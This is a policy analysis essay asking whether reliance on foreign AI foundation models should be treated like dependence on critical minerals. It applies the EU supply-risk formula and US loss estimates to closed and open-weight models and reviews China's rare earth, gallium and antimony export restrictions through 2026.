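# Should reliance on foreign AI foundation models be treated like dependence on critical minerals?

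## The two kinds of dependence being compared

A critical mineral is one that a government lists as important to its economy or armed forces and vulnerable to supply disruptions. The American list has more than fifty minerals, including nearly all the rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are most important for making strong magnets. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other companies use to build products such as chatbots, coding tools and software that sorts customer complaints. Most countries import both. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and firms in the United States and China make nearly all of the strongest foundation models.

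Governments have worried about critical minerals at least since 2010, when China stopped rare earth exports to Japan. They usually respond with stockpiles, subsidies for mines and refineries in friendlier countries, guaranteed prices, and agreements with suppliers. Dependence on foreign AI models is a newer worry. It stopped being hypothetical in June 2026, when an American export order led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users everywhere. Whether the same responses would suit AI models depends first on what an importer relies on in each case.

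### From a mine to a motor

The magnet in an electric car's motor is an alloy of iron, boron and two rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium. *Rare Earths and Industry*, a National University of Singapore briefing (Bedford, 2025), calls heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium indispensable for magnets that must work at high temperatures, as in electric cars, offshore wind turbines and advanced weapons.

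The magnet starts as ore containing rare earths, which are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom occur in rich deposits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026), even a high-grade deposit usually holds less than 10 percent rare earths by weight, often with several of the metals in the same crystals. Miners crush and mill the ore and concentrate the useful minerals. A separation plant then splits the concentrate into oxides, one for each element. In *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy supply, describes separation as the technical core of processing because the metals are so chemically similar that they are hard to separate.

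Another plant turns the oxide into metal about 99.9 percent pure and melts it with iron and boron to make an alloy. The magnet maker grinds the alloy to powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field to align the grains, and heats it until it fuses. Motor manufacturers can use the material only after these steps.

China's share of the rare-earth magnet supply chain grows at each stage from the mine to the finished magnet. In 2024, according to the IEA, China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and produced 94 percent of sintered magnets (those made by fusing powder). Its share of sintered magnets was about half in 2005. China has even more control over dysprosium and terbium, because nearly all commercial deposits of the heavier rare earths are in southern China and neighboring Myanmar.

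A country that mines rare earths can still depend heavily on imports. American mines produced 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, second only to China's 270,000, but the United States still relied on imports for 67 percent of its supply of most of these metals. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organization, argues that China's control of processing and intermediate goods gives it control over the manufacturing of finished goods in other countries. American carmakers warned in June 2025 that a shortage of magnets would shut down production lines within weeks.

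China exported only 58,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2024, which the IEA estimates is enough for components in millions of cars, industrial motors or aircraft. But importers need new magnets every year, because each one stays in the motor it was built into.

### From chips to an answer

An AI product also has a longer supply chain than its buyers tend to notice. In the University of Cambridge study *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided that chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. They compared it with 117 policy documents and found that governments mostly name familiar items at the end of the chain, such as language models and capital investment, and miss the materials, design, packaging and networking hardware that make those items usable.

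An assistant that answers customers' questions on a bank's website depends first on specialized chips. An American company such as Nvidia designs them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuit patterns onto silicon. A model developer then fills a data center with these chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey study, describes a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit at the frontier in 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts.

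The developer trains the model on that cluster, using a great deal of money and electricity. The model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and after each attempt the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its next prediction. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The final numbers, called weights, are saved as a file and determine how the model behaves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

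A trained model is a file that produces answers only when somebody runs it. Running it is called inference, and it happens each time a customer types a question. Inference takes far fewer chips than training, but a big model still needs a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more accelerators (specialized chips) to run Kimi K3.

AI production is concentrated differently from magnet production. No single country dominates every stage, since even the leaders need Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. But at the stage of the finished model, Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries, which they call "producer states". Because the two are rivals, a company that Washington refuses a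 model can often turn to a Chinese one, while a manufacturer that China refuses magnets has very few other places to buy them.

### Two ways to depend on a foreign model

"Dependence on foreign models" covers two quite different situations, distinguished by who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells use of the model as a service. Open-weight developers publish them, so anyone can download and run the model. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, most top American models are closed, while many Chinese firms publish weights that developers anywhere can adapt and run on their own computers.

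When a European bank builds its assistant on a closed American model, the bank's software sends each customer's question, with any account details the model needs, over the internet to computers that the American provider controls. The model runs there and returns its answer as text. This is called API access, after the application programming interface, the agreed format in which one program sends requests to another. The bank never holds any part of the model. If the provider withdraws access, or its government orders it to, the next request fails, and the bank has no stockpile of answers to use instead.

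Buying through an intermediary would not have helped in June 2026 either. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies using the Anthropic models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier.

An American software company that runs a Chinese open-weight model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, is in nearly the opposite position. It downloads the weights and runs them on its own or rented machines. Its customers' questions need not reach Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot shut the model off. The company will often train the model further on its own data, which produces a derivative. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

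The company still depends on its supplier for new versions. Models age quickly, and a developer that published this year's weights may withhold next year's or charge for them. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (2026) mentions reports that Beijing is looking at ways to restrict foreigners' access to Chinese models, possibly including downloads.

The other tie is the model's training, because the company's copy keeps any tendencies the developer put into the model, deliberately or by accident. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months of 2026 examining American use of Chinese models, and received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Their chairmen stress that a firm can adapt a model, rename it and build it into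 other products without disclosing where it came from.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" for middle powers than reliance on foreign proprietary ones, though it adds that relying on open models may still be a problem of dependence. Its judgment seems right for the risk of losing access, but less obviously right for the risk of hidden behavior, since whoever holds a copy of the model has to find any fault alone.

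A model's country of origin also does not determine whether its weights are open. Meta, an American company, pioneered the release of open weights, and a European bank can run Chinese weights as easily as an American startup can. Many firms that use open-weight models rent inference from a company that hosts them instead of downloading the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of founders backed by the startup investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models, mainly through American inference providers or on their own hardware. (The figure comes from a letter by an association of startups lobbying to keep such models available.) Even if such a firm uses a model trained abroad, a foreign government could not cut off its service, because the operator is domestic.

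### Who compares models with minerals

Few writers explicitly compare reliance on foreign AI models to dependence on critical minerals. Policy writing often mentions minerals and AI together, but usually because AI hardware is made with minerals. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Access to Critical Minerals Is the Achilles Heel of Trump's AI Ambitions* discusses the gallium in advanced semiconductors and the dysprosium that keeps data storage devices from overheating. Other writing treats minerals as a source of leverage. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* advises Australia to invest in its critical minerals partly to help it negotiate access to American frontier models.

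Writers who argue by analogy use cases other than critical minerals. The two House chairmen start with the Chinese drone maker DJI and with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of cheap telecom equipment that Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, called cheap Chinese models another example of "the Huawei strategy" in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, cites the Chinese firms that built Ethiopia's phone network. Ethiopia's government lost so much bargaining power that it had to split a follow-on contract between two Chinese suppliers.

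Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare models with combat aircraft, arguing that a country that buys them abroad and cannot design its own will always need a foreign partner. ROC's *Tech Dependence Is the New Oil Dependence* (2025) uses oil as the comparison, though ROC sells American-made AI and so has an interest in the conclusion.

Woodward and Rogoyski come closest to the mineral argument, though they don't make it. They want dependent states to seek standing assurances like those governments already use for security of supply in energy and defense, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. Their preferred precedent is satellite navigation. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems because the United States could deny them GPS in a crisis.

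These analogies concern different dangers. The main fear about Huawei was what its installed radios might do, not that it would stop shipping them. That makes telecom a natural comparison for an American firm with Chinese weights on its servers. With energy, GPS and rare earths, the danger is that the supplier cuts off access, which is the European bank's problem.

### The argument for equal treatment

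The case for treating models like minerals therefore has to be put together from its neighbors. It has four premises:

1. The input is vital to the economy or to security.
2. It comes from a few foreign suppliers whose governments may withhold it.
3. It is slow to replace.
4. An input that meets the first three conditions calls for security-of-supply measures, such as reserves, alternative suppliers and agreed guarantees of access.

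For rare earths, the first three are easy to defend. The IEA estimates that if China fully enforced the export controls it announced in 2025, production worth $6.5 trillion a year outside China would be at risk. Replacement is also slow. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) finds that the refineries now planned to diversify supply could handle only about two-thirds of expected mine output by 2035, and the planned magnet plants about one-third.

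Dependence on foundation models is more debatable. Woodward and Rogoyski think that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defense, and the policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a country with weaker AI than its attackers accepts a security deficit it cannot tolerate. Yet Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the risk is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. Since June 2026, it has been fairly clear that both producer states could withhold models. It is less clear how far a refusal would limit access, because the Chinese lab Z.ai released a model that anyone could download the day after the American order, as Lawfare recounts.

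How quickly a state could replace a foreign model depends on how capable the replacement must be. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski see no state outside the two producers on a credible path to matching them. They also report that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's. Such a model is good enough for sorting complaints or reading security logs, but may not be good enough against an attacker using this year's.

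The fourth premise is a policy rule that governments developed for bulk physical goods, and it faces two objections when applied to models. First, an importer that already holds a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, so it needs no second shipment, and the supplier cannot take back the first. Second, models can have faults from training that are present in every copy, so a government that secures its supply of a model may still be relying on a faulty one.

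## What makes a supply critical, and whether foundation models qualify

The first three premises of the argument for equal treatment are that an input is vital, that a few foreign governments can withhold it, and that it is slow to replace. Governments already measure something similar for minerals. In 2008, the US National Research Council proposed judging a metal's "criticality" by how risky its supply is and how much a shortage would hurt (Blengini et al., 2017). Officials in Europe and the United States still use both criteria but calculate them quite differently.

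### How Europe scores a raw material

The European Commission published its first list of critical raw materials in 2011 and has updated it every three years since. *Study on the Critical Raw Materials for the EU 2023* (Grohol and Veeh, 2023) assessed 87 materials for the 2023 list. A material counts as critical if it scores at least 2.8 for economic importance and at least 1.0 for supply risk. The European Union wrote the calculation into law in its Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024.

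To score a material's economic importance, the Commission assigns each of its uses to an industry and finds the value that industry adds to the economy in a year. It averages those values, weighted by the share of the material that goes to each use, on a scale where the largest industry gets 10, then applies a discount for substitutes. Construction aggregates (sand, gravel and crushed stone), for example, have no substitute, and the Commission assigns all of them to the industry that makes glass, cement and similar products, which adds about €65 billion a year. The largest industry, machinery, adds €204 billion, so aggregates score 3.2 and clear the threshold. The score depends on the size of the industry using the material, although a large industry can sometimes do without a small input.

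Supply risk is more elaborate. Blengini, Blagoeva and colleagues (2017), in *Methodology for Establishing the EU List of Critical Raw Materials*, give this formula:

supply risk = [W × IR/2 + E × (1 − IR/2)] × (1 − R) × SI

- W is the concentration of worldwide supply, and E is the concentration of Europe's own supply (what it produces plus what it imports). For each, take every supplying country's share, square it, multiply it by a governance score and a trade parameter, and add up the results. Squaring makes a single dominant supplier count for much more than several small ones.
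- The governance score runs from 0 to 10 and comes from World Bank indicators. Higher is worse: the United States has 2.68 and China 5.68.
- The trade parameter is 0.8 for EU members and 1 for a foreign country that doesn't restrict exports. It rises with export taxes, quotas and bans, up to a maximum of 2.
- IR is import reliance, the share of consumption that net imports cover. If Europe imports everything, W and E count for half each. If it imports nothing, only E counts.
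- R is the share of demand that recycled scrap meets. The Commission treats scrap as a risk-free source.
- SI is the substitution index. It is 1 if nothing can replace the material and lower if something can, but only proven substitutes that are on the market today count.

The Commission runs the calculation for mining and for processing where the data allow, keeps the higher score, and averages five years of data.

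Dysprosium, which keeps magnets working in hot motors, shares the highest score on the 2023 list with several other heavy rare earths. China did all of the world's processing from 2016 to 2020, so its squared share is 1. With a governance score of 5.68 and a trade parameter of 1.0, W is 5.68. Europe imports all its dysprosium, so W and E would normally count equally, but the trade data were too poor, so Grohol and Veeh used W alone. Recycling meets 1 percent of demand, which gives a factor of 0.99, and the substitution index is also 0.99. The score is therefore 5.68 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 5.57, which rounds to the published 5.6.

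The formula has some gaps. Blengini and colleagues leave out licensing requirements because they are hard to quantify, so a country that requires an export permit for every shipment gets the same trade parameter as one that lets everything leave freely. Grohol and Veeh admit that the nickel score does not reflect who owns the mines, and that the rubber score does not reflect a cartel of producing countries. Scores can also change sharply. Between 2020 and 2023, gallium's rose from 1.3 to 3.9, while germanium's fell from 3.9 to 1.8. IFPEN, a French energy research institute, calls geographical concentration the most common indicator of supply risk, but notes that many researchers doubt such indicators and want empirical evidence for them.

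A material can also make the EU's list without meeting the threshold. Copper scores only 0.1 for supply risk but is listed because the EU automatically includes "strategic" materials, those that matter for clean energy, digital technology, defense and aerospace. A government could likewise list foundation models without relying on a formula.

### How the United States estimates the damage

The US Geological Survey used to combine indicators in much the same way. For the 2025 list, *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the output that would be lost if one country stopped supplying one mineral to the United States for a year. It repeats this for each mineral and each country that produces it, which makes more than 1,200 scenarios for 84 minerals.

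For each scenario, Nassar and colleagues work out the new price and quantity, given how buyers and sellers respond to prices and how much spare capacity remains elsewhere. They use tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate the resulting loss of gross domestic product (GDP), then multiply that loss by the probability of the scenario.

The recommended threshold for listing a mineral is an expected loss above $2 million a year. The largest expected loss is nearly $4.5 billion. A mineral below that threshold can still qualify if the United States has only one domestic producer, because a failure there would break the supply chain. The Federal Register notice of the final list (2025) gives the same two criteria.

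The European and American methods can give different results for the same mineral. Europe added arsenic to its critical list in 2023 because the industries that use it had grown relative to others. Two years later, the Geological Survey recommended taking arsenic off the American list.

American law limits the critical minerals list to "minerals, elements, substances, or materials", so a foundation model could not be on it. But the law's other conditions would make sense for a model: the item must be essential to the economy or national security, have a supply chain vulnerable to disruption, and serve an essential function in making some product.

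### What the evidence on models measures

Applying the European Commission's criticality method to foundation models requires each supplier country's market share. The Commission can measure this for dysprosium in tonnes, but the evidence for models is a mix of rankings, file counts, surveys and company documents, none of which quite measures market share.

On concentration, Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for computing power and top-ranked models measure the capacity to build strong models, but not how much of the world's work runs on American models and how much on Chinese ones. Singh and Sengupta (2025) write in *Sovereign AI* that large private American companies dominate AI infrastructure, foundation models, data and benchmarks, but they don't measure that dominance.

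The strongest evidence on American use of Chinese open-weight models comes from the House Homeland Security Committee and a partner House committee, which obtained internal evaluation records as well as briefings. They conclude that use is already wide, from startups to Fortune 500 companies, and that much of it is hard to track. Their documents cover three companies, so they are good evidence of how and why a firm adopts a Chinese model but weaker evidence of how many firms have done so.

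Luong counts uploaded files of Qwen derivatives, but one derivative inside a popular product could matter more than thousands that nobody runs. The survey of Y Combinator founders measures use directly, but it covers only the startups that answered and doesn't separate open-weight models by country.

Price seems to explain much of the adoption. The House committees name cost, customization and near-frontier performance as the reasons customers adopt these models, and find that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the United States bet on frontier models as a national strategy, and that cheaper open models may be undercutting that strategy.

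The low prices may not last. According to the House committees, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. Some of their new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The same problem can arise with minerals, where a cheap, concentrated supply gets the same criticality score whether or not the supplier is selling at a loss.

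### Scores for the two kinds of dependence

The table below compares dysprosium with the two situations from the previous section: a European country that buys mostly American closed models through API access, and American firms that run Chinese open-weight models on hardware they own or rent. Inputs with an asterisk are illustrative guesses. The governance scores come from the Commission. Shares are based on the developer's country, regardless of where the servers are, because the developer's government is the one that can order a cutoff.

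| | Dysprosium in Europe | American services in Europe | Chinese weights in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide supply | China 100% | US 70%\*, China 30%\* | China 80%\*, US 20%\* |
| Importer's own supply | not counted | US 90%\*, China 10%\* | China 80%\*, US 20%\* |
| Weighted concentration | 5.68 | 2.03 | 3.72 |
| Met by recycling, or by weights already held | 1% | 0%\* | 90%\* |
| Substitution index | 0.99 | 0.9\* | 0.9\* |
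| Supply risk | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

For the European buyer, W is 0.7² × 2.68 + 0.3² × 5.68 = 1.82, and E is 0.9² × 2.68 + 0.1² × 5.68 = 2.23. With import reliance at 100 percent, the formula averages the two to get 2.03, which the substitution index lowers to 1.8. This score is above the threshold of 1.0 but less than a third of dysprosium's.

A score of 1.8 isn't reassuring, though. Antimony and germanium both scored 1.8 in 2023, and Nassar and colleagues report that China has restricted or banned exports of both to the United States.

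The European buyer's score also depends heavily on the governance term, and would be 3.6 if the United States had China's governance score. The World Bank indicators are a reasonable guide to whether a country will keep its mines open and its contracts enforceable, but they don't capture the risk of an order like the one in June 2026, which came from a stable, wealthy democracy. The Geological Survey's 2022 list used a better measure, weighting concentration by each producing country's willingness, as well as its ability, to keep supplying the United States.

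The trade term has the same problem. If the United States banned model exports outright, its trade parameter would rise to 1.7 (1 plus the American share of world supply) and the European score to 2.9. A license requirement, however strict, would leave the score at 1.8.

Models can't literally be recycled, because running one doesn't use it up or leave scrap. But the formula counts recycling because a foreign government can't interrupt that supply, and weights already on a firm's own machines serve the same purpose. If 90 percent of the American firms' work could continue on weights they hold, their score would drop from 3.3 to 0.3. It would stay under the threshold as long as that share was above about 70 percent. A European buyer could similarly keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback. If that model could do half the work, the European score would fall to 0.9.

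Stored model weights have an advantage over scrap as a reserve because one copy can serve any number of users, but unlike scrap, they become outdated.

The formula is most misleading in the low score it gives Chinese weights. It puts the American firms that use them at almost no risk, yet their dependence is the one that worries the House committees. The formula has no term for how a material behaves after delivery, because a tonne of dysprosium oxide behaves the same whoever refined it. A hidden fault in a model therefore doesn't raise the score, and holding more copies lowers it even if every copy has the fault.

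Economic importance is harder to score, because the Commission's 2023 study counts only manufacturing industries, while banks and software companies are among the heaviest users of models. The 2024 Act refers more broadly to sectors of the economy, which would include banks and software companies. Scoring would still require knowing each sector's share of model use, and the House committees could not establish where the Chinese models are. The Commission's discount for substitutes is at most 30 percent, however, so a raw score of 4 is always enough. The threshold is low, and if aggregates pass it, foundation models probably would too.

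Singh and Sengupta propose a formula for AI in which a country's sovereignty is a weighted sum of its domestic capacity in data, computing, models and "normative alignment", meaning local languages and values. Openness to foreign AI brings diminishing benefits and a steadily growing penalty for exposure. The formula helps with dividing up a budget, because capacity in models depends partly on having both data and computing. But it applies the same exposure penalty to every unit of openness, whether the country uses a foreign service that someone can switch off or runs model weights on a domestic server. The mineral formula, with held model weights in place of scrap, is a better starting point for judging dependence.

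### How long a replacement takes

The argument's third premise is that replacement is slow, but neither formula includes the time it takes to switch. Under the European law, however, officials choosing strategic materials must consider how long new projects take to start adding supply.

For a company that uses a model through API access, the change itself can be small. Engineers point the software at a different provider and adjust the format of its requests. The work is in everything the company has built around the old model:

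- Prompts, the written instructions that go with each request, are usually tuned to one model by trial and error. Another model may misread them or answer in a format the software can't handle.
- Fine-tuning, further training on the company's own data, changes one particular set of weights. The company can keep the data but has to repeat the training on the new model.
- Testing means running the new model on a large set of real tasks and checking the answers, because its mistakes will be different ones. In a bank, compliance staff may have to approve it again.
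- Integrations, such as permission to search a customer database or issue a refund, need new checks, since a model that uses these tools slightly differently can do real damage.

The House committees say that replacing the derivatives of a Chinese model can take "months of work". This general estimate comes from a foreword by two chairmen who want American firms to use fewer such models, so it may be high. It also leaves out the time a company needs to discover that a product it bought contains the model, which is harder than finding a Huawei radio on a tower. After the June 2026 order, a strong open-weight model was available within a day, but having a model to download is only the start of switching.

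Mineral supply takes much longer to diversify. Importers have known about their dependence on China for rare earths since 2010, and China still does nearly all the refining. The European supply-risk score for heavy rare earths was 4.7 in 2014 and 5.1 in 2023, even though Europe's list of critical materials is meant to encourage investment in other suppliers. The IEA estimates that the refineries now planned to diversify supply would still fall well short in 2035.

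So the third premise looks much weaker for models than for rare earths, but the comparison is a little unfair because it sets the months needed to switch to an existing model supplier against the decades needed to create a new rare earth supplier. Creating a new supplier of frontier models would also be slow, if a third country could do it at all. Models are quick to replace because two rival states produce them and firms in one of those states give weights away. If Beijing restricted foreign access to its best models, as it has reportedly considered, while Washington was restricting its own, an importer would have whatever weights it already held and would face a wait closer to the time it takes to build a refinery.

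### When the substitute is worse

A substitute also has to be good enough. The Commission accounts for this by lowering a material's economic importance score according to how well a substitute performs and what it costs. The score falls by 30 percent if the substitute performs as well and costs the same or less, and by 20 percent if it performs worse at the same cost. It does not fall if the substitute performs worse and costs more than twice as much. This seems about right for a bank sorting complaints, since a person can correct the few extra mistakes.

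In cyber defense, a somewhat weaker model seems to be an inadequate substitute. A defender's model has to be good enough to find the flaws that an attacker's model finds, so a modest difference in ability can decide whether a break-in succeeds. An importer may replace a lost model within three months and still be worse off for as long as the replacement is less capable. This is the strongest objection to the argument that foundation models aren't critical because importers can switch quickly.

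An American-style estimate can separate the loss from waiting to switch from the loss from using a worse substitute. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign models add $10 billion a year to a country's output, that a year-long cutoff has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, and that the best substitute is 10 percent less valuable. If switching takes three months, during which the country gets nothing, it loses $2.5 billion while waiting and $0.75 billion from using the substitute for the rest of the year. The expected loss is 2 percent of the total, or $65 million a year. If firms had tested a fallback and could switch in a week, the expected loss would fall to about $23 million, more than four-fifths of it from the substitute's lower value. Both figures are far above the Geological Survey's $2 million line. Preparation removes most of the loss from waiting, but only a better substitute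 reduces the other loss.

The gap between the best American models and the best open-weight ones has been shrinking, at least in cybersecurity. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also called Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Its abilities were comparable to those of Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. An importer cut off from American models could use it instead, but attackers can download it too.

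The Chinese substitutes may themselves depend on American models. The Commission's substitution index gives less credit to a substitute that is mined mainly as a by-product, since its supply depends on demand for the other material. Chinese models might deserve less credit for a similar reason. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American frontier models and copy their abilities, a form of distillation. It is hard to know how much of the Chinese developers' progress this explains, and the committees have an interest in a high estimate. But if it explains a good part, an American cutoff that kept the best models away from everyone abroad would also slow the improvement of the models that importers would switch to.

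## How mineral export restrictions have worked

A supply-risk score estimates how exposed an importer is, but it can't show what a supplier's government will do with that exposure. For minerals, past export restrictions provide some evidence. Most of the recent cases involve China, which has restricted exports to put pressure on other governments several times since 2023 and may have done so in 2010.

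### The disputed embargo of 2010

On September 7, 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain, and about two weeks later traders reported that Chinese customs officers were holding back rare earths bound for Japan. Japan released the captain on September 24, but traders said shipments did not return to normal until November. China never announced a ban and denied that one existed.

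Most press accounts, including The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026), treat this as an embargo that Beijing ordered. Some scholars doubt it. Amy King and Shiro Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that China had cut its export quotas for all countries in July, before the collision, and that Japanese imports did not fall uniformly across ports afterwards. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston reached a similar view from the port figures that year. But many Japanese trading firms told their government about delays, and monthly totals could easily miss a hold of a few weeks. An informal slowdown that varied from port to port would fit both the port figures and the firms' reports, while a nationwide ban would not fit the port figures well.

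China cut its rare earth export quota for the second half of 2010 by 72 percent from a year earlier, which probably did more damage than any embargo. Prices of several rare earths outside China rose more than tenfold by the summer of 2011, then lost most of that gain by the end of 2012.

The United States, the European Union and Japan brought a World Trade Organization (WTO) case against China in March 2012, challenging its published quotas and export taxes but not the alleged embargo. China argued that it was conserving a scarce resource, but the WTO panel concluded that the quotas served industrial policy, and the Appellate Body upheld the ruling against China in August 2014. China scrapped the quotas in January 2015, four and a half years after the cut that led to the dispute.

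### Gallium, germanium and antimony

In July 2023, days after the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licenses from August 1. Chip and radar makers use gallium, while germanium goes into infrared lenses and optical fiber. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August. Shipments resumed in the autumn, after China granted the first licenses.

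In September 2024, China began requiring licenses to export antimony, as it already did for gallium and germanium. Exports of antimony, which is used in flame retardants and ammunition, fell 97 percent between September and October, and the price in Europe more than tripled over the year. On December 3, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China, China banned exports of all three to the United States.

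The US Geological Survey estimated that a complete export ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion. That is a serious loss for the companies involved, but only about 0.01 percent of national output.

China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. It has since extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate clause of the same 2024 notice still bars exports of "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military applications) to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

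### Magnets and the 2025 trade war

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licenses for seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them. The rule applied to every destination and did not ban exports, but China's magnet exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, 74 percent less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago assembly plant for a week that month, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car in Japan. In early June, Europe's association of car-parts makers said that China had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications from its industry, and that some European production lines had already stopped.

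The European Commission's supply-risk formula, which ignores licensing, would have missed this disruption.

After American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June, Washington lifted recent curbs on selling chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts to China, and Beijing approved more export licenses. China's magnet shipments to the United States rose from 46 tonnes in May to 353 in June.

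On October 9, 2025, China announced much broader rules that added five more rare earths and processing equipment to the controlled list and, for the first time, covered goods made in other countries. A German magnet maker would have needed Beijing's permission to sell a magnet to a customer in a third country if Chinese dysprosium made up as little as 0.1 percent of the magnet's value. The United States has long applied a similar rule to foreign chips made with American technology.

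Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, and each side then suspended some of its measures for a year. China suspended the October rules, including provisions on foreign-made goods that were due to start in December 2025 and had not yet taken effect. The United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

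China's pause on the October rules was due to end on November 10, 2026. The day before, China extended it to January 10, 2027, and gave no further details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause never covered the April 2025 licensing system. Exporters still need case-by-case licenses for dysprosium and terbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

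Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to keep the truce going, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips just before the meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) consider the truce fragile.

### Japan and Europe in 2026

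China increased pressure on Japan while easing it on the United States. In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could prompt a response by Japanese forces. On January 6, 2026, China tightened its controls on dual-use exports to Japan. It did not specify which items it meant (Chavez, 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*), so companies had to work out the scope from which goods stopped arriving.

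Chinese customs data show fairly well how mineral export restrictions have worked. Besides The Straits Times' report, the table draws on Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, 凤凰网's *中国氧化钇1至9月对日出口降至18吨，较去年同期887吨骤减约98%* (2026), News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July* and China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

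| Chinese exports to Japan, 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium | None from January to at least May | Japan Today |
| Yttrium oxide | 18 tonnes in January–September, against 887 a year earlier | 凤凰网 |
| Tungsten carbide | None from February to July | News On Japan |
| Rare earth magnets | Down 52 percent in July and 17 percent in August, year on year | China Economic Review |
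| Natural flake graphite | Down 36.5 percent in August, year on year | China Economic Review |
| Light rare earths | No major disruption by June | The Straits Times |

China's Foreign Ministry justifies the controls on security grounds, according to a spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). But the controls came a few weeks after Takaichi's remarks, and China has continued to supply some refined metals, which suggests a political purpose too. The Straits Times judged that Beijing was trying to hurt Japan without provoking the United States.

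Prices show how scarce some of these materials have become. Yttrium costs about $9 a kilogram in China and $1,150 to $1,175 outside it, according to *FT*, a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting (Наумова, 2026). The same reporting said Japan's yttrium stocks would last only a few months, though the Japanese government denies that they are about to run out. One large Japanese maker of electronic parts told reporters that it was producing from inventory. By July, company filings showed the shortage starting to affect the wider economy (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026, *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*). In November, a group of former officials and other experts warned that Japan might have to ration rare earths among industries (유, 2026, *中 수출 규제 지속 땐 日 경제 비상사태*).

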